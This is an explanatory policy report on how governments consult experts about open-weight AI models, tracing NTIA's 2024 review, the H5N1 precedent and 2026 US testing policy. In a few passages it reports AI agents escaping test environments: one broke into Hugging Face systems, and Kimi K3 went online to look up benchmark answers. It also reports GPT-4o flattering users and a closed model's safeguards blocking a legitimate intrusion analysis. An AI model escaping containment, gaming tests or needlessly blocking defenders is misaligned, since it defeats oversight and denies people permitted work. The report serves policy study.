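# How governments convene experts on the risks of open-weight AI models, and where the experts still disagree

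## What are open-weight models, and why do governments consult experts about them?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, change and run because its developer has published its weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning that their weights stay with the developer and people use the models through a service the developer controls. Publishing weights gives many people a powerful tool at little cost, and nobody can take it back. Governments have asked companies, academic researchers and their own security agencies how much harm such releases could do.

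### What a developer publishes

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them each time it produces output, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in early November 2026. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the files, a few lines of code for loading them, and a licence specific to the model. People in the field use "release" to mean putting the weights where the public can download them.

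Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, uses the phrase while explaining that for AI it mostly means open weights. The term is stricter for ordinary software, where it means that anyone may study, use, modify and share the underlying code, according to *Openness as Antidote* from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Someone who has only a model's weights can run and alter it, but cannot tell which texts it was trained on or repeat the training. For that they would also need the training code and data. A few developers release these, such as the research institute Ai2 with its OLMo models (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*), but most do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable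 open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, distinguishes seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can use to models released in full.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
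|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train the model further for their own needs, without holding the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it themselves | DeepSeek R1 |
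| Weights, data and code, with conditions | Study and rebuild the model within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Study, rebuild, change and share it freely | OLMo (Ai2) |

A model can move down this table but not back up. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats that asymmetry as one of the defining features of the subject. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. It describes how Z.AI used the intermediate levels for its GLM-5.3 model, in what is known as a staged release. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

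### What changes once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block requests, ban customers and replace the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show how open weights change this. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Later that year, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. If someone found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

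Safeguards are also weaker once a model's weights are released. Many safeguards are filters, separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and a person running the model on their own machine can leave them off. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the downloaded weights, but the new owner can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that only one skilled person needs to do this work, since others can then download the altered copy.

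This loss of control over the product has some limits. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to a determined person who has a copy or knows someone who does. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models fit on a personal device while others need specialised machines. Few individuals could run, let alone retrain, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest models will come mainly from well-resourced actors. If so, hardware requirements offer more protection against lone amateurs than against criminal groups or hostile states.

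### The benefits

The same loss of central control makes open weights useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a release lets people who could never afford that build on the result. People's Daily reports that AI Singapore adapted a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to the languages of Southeast Asia. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to work on a phone with no signal. Hospitals, banks and others can use open models while keeping sensitive records on their own premises. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which an API does not expose, and check a developer's claims. Open models are also cheap. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, cites a study that put the average price of proprietary models at six times that of open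 ones. The telecom company AT&T already uses open models for about a quarter of its AI work and expects the share to reach 80%. Advocates also argue that open weights keep a handful of firms and countries from controlling the technology alone.

Open-weight models can also help defenders against cyberattacks, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, presumably because investigating an attack looks much like preparing one. The company then completed the analysis with an open-weight model from Z.AI running on its own systems, according to American Action Forum. By 24 July, dozens of technology companies had signed a letter against premature restrictions on open models, according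 to Columbia IGP.

### The feared harms

Cyberattacks are the most immediate worry. A model that writes software well can also find and exploit flaws in it, and an attacker who runs one privately leaves the developer no record of its use. Moonshot tried to address this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cuts seem to have had a modest effect. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, solved 33.3%. So within about four months the public received a far more capable hacking tool from a developer that was trying to limit that ability.

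The gravest concern is that a model could guide someone without scientific training through work on biological weapons that now takes an expert. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That is much weaker evidence than showing that the models would help. But if the danger is real, open weights make it harder to contain, because Casper and colleagues judge that the usual protections (safety training, filters and rules that the developer enforces) give no reliable assurance after a release.

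Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, who draw on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material. A company that hosts an image generator can refuse these requests and mark every picture as artificial, but someone running a modified copy at home can avoid the refusals and remove the marking, which makes the pictures harder for platforms and investigators to recognise. The models used don't need to be close to the most capable available, so rules that cover only those "frontier" models would miss this harm.

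Loss of control means an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot stop. Open weights are less clearly the problem here than with other risks. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. One of the two organisations behind the framework sells open-weight models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the events of summer 2026 do not contradict it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, and in August it emerged that the open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Open models are harder to fix, though, because a developer can correct a closed model for every user at once, while anyone who builds on an open one inherits its faults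 and may never install the fix.

Specialists disagree sharply about how much a given open-weight release adds to what people could already do without it, which they call its marginal risk.

### Who makes the leading models

Most of the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into a single score, and in November Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led its comparison page, *开放权重模型比较*, with 46 points. The next five developers were within three points of each other: DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 33, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had 32, the best American entry, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, had 31, and models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Ant had 30 each. France's Mistral had 26. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models.

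Chinese companies became prominent developers of open-weight models only recently. When the US government reviewed open-weight models in July 2024, it named seven developers as examples, including Meta, Google and Mistral, but none from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched a leading OpenAI model of the time on several tests, and other Chinese companies followed. Developers elsewhere now build on their work. According to American Action Forum, Hugging Face hosts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. Many of the releases that worry US and UK officials therefore come from companies they do not regulate.

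### Why governments ask for help

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, carried out the 2024 survey after President Biden ordered it to consult the public on open weights. It published its findings as the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). A different US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models for the government and is part of NIST, the national standards institute. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models and carries out research. AISI staff also help run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, and several AISI researchers co-wrote Casper's paper.

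These bodies convene outsiders because nobody holds all the evidence. A developer knows what went into its model and how it performed in private tests, and if the developer also runs a closed service, it can see how customers try to abuse it. It does not know what hostile states and terrorist groups are attempting. Bengio and colleagues note, in discussing the theft of weights, that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Security agencies have that intelligence but did not build the models. Academics and independent laboratories produce much of the public research on how safeguards fail under tampering, but they struggle to find out where released models have gone and what people do with them. There is also no settled industry practice to rely on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safety standards across the industry as uneven.

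Governments have to judge an open-weight model before its release, using whatever evidence companies, agencies and researchers can gather together. With a closed model, they can wait for more evidence before acting, much as they can with most technologies, because the developer can monitor what happens and change course. In 2024, NTIA warned that unless research and monitoring improved, the evidence to justify restricting a model might arrive only after someone had already built or released it.

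## What can a government contribute that companies and researchers cannot?

Governments can bring classified intelligence about attackers to the study of a model. They can also give rival companies a lawful way to share data, pay for research that no firm would fund, and act on what they learn. How much of this they achieve depends on how they convene people, because a public call for comments and a confidential test of an unreleased model produce very different information.

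### Five ways to convene

| Form | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Anyone who cares to write | Comments on a question or a draft | A revised document, or a report with policy advice |
| Appointed expert panel | Specialists whom officials choose | Research, expert testimony, sometimes secret briefings | Findings and recommendations |
| Standards consortium | Organisations that sign a contract | Staff time, data, models, test methods | Draft standards and measurement tools |
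| Confidential testing agreement | A developer and a government tester | An unreleased model, often without its safeguards | Feedback for the developer and an assessment for officials |
| Jointly funded research | Public bodies, companies, universities | Money, computing power, access to models | Papers and tools |

Open consultation is the easiest form to join. According to NIST, CAISI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. US agencies usually publish the comments they receive, so dissent stays on the record in the dissenter's own words, though officials decide how much weight to give it. But nobody puts trade secrets or intelligence in a public letter, so a consultation such as NTIA's in 2024 collects arguments more easily than data.

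An appointed panel can examine evidence that isn't public. AISI supports one such panel, the group of scientists who write the International AI Safety Report. Panels can also record dissent more exactly than any other way of convening experts, by counting votes and publishing the minority's reasons, if their rules allow it. They tend to fail when the officials who choose the members and speakers also steer the conclusions.

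The main standards consortium is the NIST AI Consortium. NIST founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. Any organisation, including a foreign one, may apply if it can contribute expertise, products, data or models, but individuals may not. None of the consortium's six task groups deals specifically with open weights. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go to private standards bodies. Another, which NIST is restarting, compares ways of testing for chemical and biological risks.

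Dissent in the consortium is hard to see from outside. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* give members a fixed text for describing their participation and tell them to make no further public statements about it, and to send NIST a draft of any opinion piece for clearance before publishing it. A member who loses an argument over a draft standard can therefore hardly tell the public why. The other common failure is delay. The consortium began work in January 2024, and in July 2026 NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August.

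Confidential testing agreements give officials the closest look at a model. CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. Disagreements mostly stay private. Nothing in the announcement would require CAISI or a developer to disclose that they disagreed about whether a model was too dangerous.

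A government can also lose access to models. AISI sees unreleased models only because developers choose to share them. In September 2026, it lost access when the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI regained access after 17 days.

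Early access matters most for open-weight models, but governments have less reach over them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in early August 2026 that the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary testing scheme. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) described preparations to include powerful ones after all. Even if the scheme covered them, it would depend on developers volunteering, and no Chinese company was among those that signed with CAISI in May.

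Jointly funded research is the loosest of the five forms. The nearest current example is a memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind that expands their research collaboration, although a partnership of this kind is not quite the same as a shared fund. Dissent is easy to find because researchers who disagree can publish competing results. The risk is that a company that supplies the money or the models can steer a project away from questions it would rather avoid, and readers can't tell from the published papers what the partners decided not to study.

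### What only a government brings

A company that tests whether its model could help build a weapon has to guess which steps stop real attackers. If the model helps only with steps attackers can already manage, the danger is smaller than the test score suggests. Security agencies may know where attackers get stuck. In the United States, these agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency, among others. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026, according to NIST. Their staff can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. An independent laboratory could copy CAISI's methods but could not obtain this knowledge on its own.

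Governments can also act as intermediaries between competitors. If several AI companies pooled details of upcoming products, or agreed among themselves to delay a release, they would risk an accusation of collusion. A public body can take each company's data separately and share only the general lessons. It can also receive material a company would never give a rival, such as a leading model with its safeguards removed. Members of the NIST consortium sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a standard US contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. The contract covers the shared research but doesn't exempt anyone from competition law, so a pact among companies to hold back their weights would probably need new legislation or explicit clearance from competition authorities.

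Public money matters most where the benefit goes to everyone. A company that sells access to a closed model gains little from research on safeguards that survive a public release, and a company that gives its weights away may struggle to charge for the extra safety. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) calls for much more investment in evaluating models, including support for academics, civil society groups and small developers. It is less clear which part of government should pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because this could overstretch its technical staff, who are its most critical asset.

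Only governments can turn a finding into a binding rule, but their testing bodies lack that power. AISI cannot legally demand a model, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. CAISI's agreements are meant to lead to voluntary improvements. The power to compel belongs to legislatures and to ministers or agencies acting under the law. Political leaders can have a large effect without using legal power. In September, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt British testers' access. Neither legal power nor political influence reaches far abroad, which limits what either can do about Chinese releases.

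### The objections

Bateman and colleagues wrote their paper after the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, brought together experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in April 2024. Their open questions included what part governments should play in evaluating models and how to divide responsibility between the public and private sectors. They worried that industry might capture officials, that politicians might interfere, that secrecy would make the results hard to trust, and that most governments lacked the skills to evaluate models.

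Capture means that officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to assess. Bateman and colleagues reply that leaving decisions to industry is no better, since competition can push companies into short-sighted choices. They propose setting different kinds of institution against one another, through measures such as independent foundations that decide the standard for release, insurers that charge more for risky behaviour, and protected channels for whistleblowers. These could help, but they would not solve AISI's problem. AISI depends on companies inviting it to test their models, so it has a reason to avoid offending them, whether or not it ever gives in to that pressure. A legal right of access would remove this dependence, but would require an act of Parliament.

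Bateman and colleagues expected national security work to be somewhat better protected from politicisation than other work on AI risks. The record since then is mixed. The American government re-established its AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Security testing continued through at least the first of these changes, and the TRAINS Taskforce grew, which supports their expectation. But a security mission does not keep politics out, since the White House asked companies to withhold from Britain models that Britain's AISI wanted for its own security testing.

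Secrecy is harder to address, because the classified knowledge that makes a government useful also prevents outsiders from checking its work. Bateman and colleagues suggest declassifying results where possible and giving selected outside experts security clearance. Both would help with the details of a test, but they don't justify keeping the testing rules secret, and companies and researchers can't usefully criticise rules they haven't seen. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August 2026 and had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

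The doubt about technical skill has held up worst, at least for Britain and the United States. In 2024 Bateman and colleagues wrote that very few governments could carry out useful evaluations, and they advised treating the new safety institutes as experiments that would need regular adjustment. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Most countries have nothing comparable. Even AISI pays less than private companies, so it may not be able to keep up.

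### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Expert advisers have faced a decision like the release of model weights before. In late 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether two scientific papers on the bird flu H5N1 were safe to publish. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. The teams had already submitted their papers, to *Science* and *Nature*, when White House security staff saw them and raised the alarm.

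The board could advise but had no legal authority over publication, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It first recommended, unanimously according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the recommendation on as a non-binding request, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

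Under this compromise, the journals would consider publishing shortened papers only if the government provided a way to get the missing details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. By March 2012 the government had not found a workable system, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). By then the evidence had also changed. The scientists had revised their papers and clarified that Fouchier's altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, heard unpublished findings about the virus in the wild, and received a classified security briefing.

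This time the NSABB voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the mutations could help health workers watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper was immediately useful to an attacker. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations, which might not resemble those that arise in nature. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

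The board had been unanimous, but more evidence divided it. Its members had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefing, yet they disagreed about whether the manuscript gave an attacker usable instructions. The board later wrote that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted with the losing side against the Fouchier paper, also disputed the process, writing to NIH that officials had designed the meeting to produce its outcome. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and he called the security briefing useless. NIH denied any bias. It replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda beforehand and sent no comments,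 and that many other members had found the briefing helpful, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

NIH had a conflict of interest, whoever was right about the agenda, because it had funded the experiments and also organised the meeting. Ehrlich (2014) argued in *H5N1* for an independent presidential commission with its own staff and budget, in which the agency that funded a piece of research would have only a limited say. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, had served on the board and voted with Osterholm. She thought secrecy had hurt the board because its members could not respond as leaks and mistaken reports spread. She also thought the review came far too late, when the papers were ready for print. Later US policies moved the main check to when an agency decides whether to fund an experiment, though Epstein notes that they still cover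 only government-funded research.

### How far the comparison goes

Much of this applies to open weights. Nobody can recall a published paper or a downloaded model, and in both cases the people who understand the work best usually want to release it. An AI panel could also apply the board's later criteria to a model's abilities with little change. The board named four signs that a study might need restricted publication: the work creates a more dangerous virus, the harm could come soon, defences are inadequate, and a misuser would need little further information or skill.

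Some differences between the two cases favour AI. The board had to read a written description and judge what a stranger might do with it, whereas testers can run a model, remove its safeguards and measure what it does. The government never found a way to share the flu data with selected people only, but AI developers can already limit access by offering a model through an API or releasing it in stages. A panel with doubts about a model could recommend one of these steps instead of choosing between full release and none.

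Other differences make the AI case harder. To act on what a paper describes, a reader still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it, whereas a model can do some of the work itself, especially in hacking, where the whole task takes place on a computer. The US government had also paid for the flu research, and the two journals were willing to wait for its advice. It has no such influence over a Chinese company that trains a model with its own money and can upload the weights whenever it likes.

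Speed may be the biggest problem. The board took 101 days between announcing its first answer and giving its second, and it had only two papers to consider. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by slightly less than 101 days. A panel that took as long to decide whether a new ability was safe to release could finish after another developer had already released it.

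## How has the United States consulted on open weights, and what came of it?

The United States has consulted outsiders about open weights both publicly and privately. In 2024, NTIA invited public comments, published its reasoning, and advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. In private talks with AI companies in 2026, the White House settled on a scheme for testing powerful models. It has not published the scheme, which reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

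### The 2024 consultation

In October 2023, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.6 told the Commerce Department to ask "the private sector, academia, civil society, and other stakeholders" about the risks and benefits of widely available weights, and about suitable policies, and then to send the president a report with recommendations. NTIA, an agency within the department, ran the consultation and wrote the report.

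The order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) repeats the order's three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

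NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024 and gave people 30 days to reply. It asked, among other things, what should count as "widely available", how the risks of open and closed models compare, and how long an open model takes to match a closed one. It received 332 comments, including from Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI, which was keeping its best models closed. NTIA also gathered views from policy and technology experts at two public events, and it based its findings largely on the comments and those events.

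NTIA's inquiry went well beyond weapons and hacking to cover public safety, relations between countries, and effects on society, competition and research. It separately discussed how uncertain the future was. Throughout, NTIA tried to judge marginal risk by comparing open-weight models with closed models, smaller models and other existing technologies, to avoid treating open weights more strictly than equally dangerous alternatives.

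### Why NTIA advised waiting

NTIA considered three policies for the government: restricting the publication of weights, continuing to evaluate open-weight models while building up its ability to respond, or accepting and perhaps promoting openness. NTIA recommended continued evaluation, which left the government able to restrict publication later.

The central finding of NTIA's report was that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out their ever being justified. Its *Recommendations* chapter explains why NTIA would not restrict weights while the question was open. Researchers, companies and regulators learn about models by working with them, so a ban would have cut off some of the evidence needed to judge whether it was right. This argument supports giving researchers access more strongly than it supports releasing weights to everyone. NTIA also described "structured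 access", under which a developer could share weights with vetted researchers but not with the public.

The finding of insufficient evidence favoured release, because American developers may publish weights unless the government stops them. NTIA also said that restrictions would be justified only if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. In effect, it advised the government to wait for more evidence while developers released weights that could not be recalled.

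NTIA's answer was to look for early warnings in closed models. Closed models usually gain an ability first, so officials who tested them could see what open-weight models would soon be able to do. This works only if officials can test the closed models and have time to act on what they find.

### Collect evidence, evaluate it, act on it

NTIA recommended three steps, starting with collecting evidence. It wanted the government to standardise tests and audits, and to require them where the law allowed, especially for closed models more capable than any open one. It also asked for criteria to decide which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. Outside researchers would get grants, computing power and access to some closed models.

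Officials would use this evidence to maintain a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and list the policies they might adopt if a model or trend crossed it. Some of the indicators NTIA suggested were technical, such as whether AI agents can manipulate their surroundings, whether a model can handle several kinds of media, and how often it makes things up. Others were social, such as how widely people use a system, or how easily they can get physical materials that would be dangerous in combination with AI.

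For hacking, for example, officials could track what share of real software flaws the best closed model can exploit. They could decide in advance to act if the score reaches, say, 50%, and list the options, such as warning companies to fix their systems or asking developers to delay publishing weights. When a closed model passed 50%, they would already have a plan for the open-weight models that would probably follow.

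The second step, evaluating the evidence, depended on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time officials have to respond between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka's estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro implies a runway of about three months at the end of 2026. NTIA's own consultation took longer, about five months from the request for comment to the report in July 2024. That is a good reason to agree on thresholds and responses before a new danger appears.

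NTIA also warned against judging a model by its size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights, too few to meet the order's definition, yet it outperformed the older 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of weights, and a personal computer can produce a convincing fake video. NTIA therefore wanted officials to consider other factors too, including the computing power and data used in training, the range of tasks a model can do, how many people rely on it, and how well it performs on tests.

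The third step was to act if the evidence crossed a threshold. The most drastic option was to block all public access to a model, including through an API. The government could instead allow hosted access but forbid publication of the weights, or require sites that distribute models to remove the restricted ones. Removal from such sites has limits, as an example from NTIA shows. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another, so no single company could take the model down.

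NTIA did not examine in detail whether the government had the legal power to do any of this. It suggested that existing export law might be enough or that Congress might have to act, and it called for advice on constitutional questions such as free speech. It recognised that restrictions would have limited effect unless other countries adopted similar ones. For some risks, it thought the government should intervene further along rather than restrict the weights, such as by controlling dangerous materials, limiting access to datasets about weapons, or improving filters for fraudulent email. These measures work regardless of which model an attacker uses or where it came from.

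The plan required skills that the government did not have. NTIA wrote that the United States could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and it urged agencies to hire technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers.

### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. NTIA's advice was never binding, so he did not need to repeal it, but the administration that had requested it had left office. No agency appears to have published an account of which recommendations it carried out, though later events partly show this.

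| What NTIA advised in 2024 | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models as a preview of open ones | In place. CAISI tests them under voluntary agreements |
| Decide which models need testing before their weights come out, and publish results where possible | Apparently not in place for American open-weight models |
| Track how far open models trail closed ones | Partly in place. CAISI has compared Chinese open-weight models with American models |
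| Keep a portfolio of risks with indicators and thresholds | A classified threshold for hacking ability, and no public sign of the rest |
| Give outside researchers computing power and access to models | Still federal policy, through a shared research facility |
| Keep the option of restricting weights | No licensing scheme. The June 2026 order does not authorise one |

Testing was the part of the plan that survived best. The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to do much of this work, continued under a new name. The part that connected evidence to decisions survived less well. Without public thresholds, a worrying test result may influence officials, but it doesn't commit them to anything, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored it.

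In July 2025 the Trump administration set out its policy on open weights in the *2025 AI Action Plan*. The plan treats open-weight models mainly as something the country needs more of. It cites the usual benefits for start-ups and organisations with sensitive data, and argues that the leading open models should be American because open models could become global standards. It leaves the decision to publish weights with the developer and asks the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

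On open models, the plan told agencies to help start-ups and academics rent large amounts of computing power without the long contracts that big suppliers often demand. It also told them to expand the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models; NTIA had also suggested using it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was to publish a new strategy for federal AI research. NTIA was to convene outsiders again, this time to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. In a little over a year, the agency's assignment had changed from assessing whether open weights were dangerous to encouraging companies to use them.

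The two policies partly overlap. NTIA had also recommended supporting openness, and under the 2025 plan, CAISI was to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks and examine Chinese models for security flaws and political bias. But the plan did not include any condition under which the government would reconsider its support for publishing weights.

It is unclear how high a priority open models remained. In August 2026, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was not on it. The omission is weak evidence of a policy change, since such a list need not name every kind of AI.

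### The order of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on testing AI models before release in May 2026, amid concern that AI could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. He cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

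The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up both a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework designed with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, would decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

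This scheme is much smaller than the one NTIA proposed. It has a threshold for hacking but none for biological weapons or loss of control. A model that crosses the threshold triggers an invitation to cooperate, and the order expressly rules out using the scheme to require licences for publishing or distributing models. The Commerce Department led the 2024 inquiry, but in 2026 the lead went to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. NIST had only a consulting role.

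The order Trump signed does not mention open weights. It defines a covered model by what the model can do, and that definition would apply equally to a model anyone could download. The timetable could work for such models too, because a developer can share a model with the government and trusted partners before publishing the weights, much as Z.AI did with security partners for GLM-5.3. Officials appear to have added the exemption for open-weight models when they worked out the details that summer.

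Another part of the order may matter more for defending against attacks that use open-weight models. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find and verify software flaws and distribute fixes. Fixing a flaw stops any attacker from exploiting it, including one using a Chinese model that the US government never had a chance to test.

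### The August framework and its exemption

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that the framework was finished. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials also had not revealed how they would measure models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials went through the framework with representatives of leading AI companies at the White House.

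Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who spoke anonymously to reporters after that meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that, under the framework, the government asked for models only from American companies whose closed models showed state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's, were exempt. Three people told Dahlkamp and colleagues at POLITICO the same thing about open models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

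The sources also told Ramkumar that companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant. The sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought it might not cover SpaceX or Meta.

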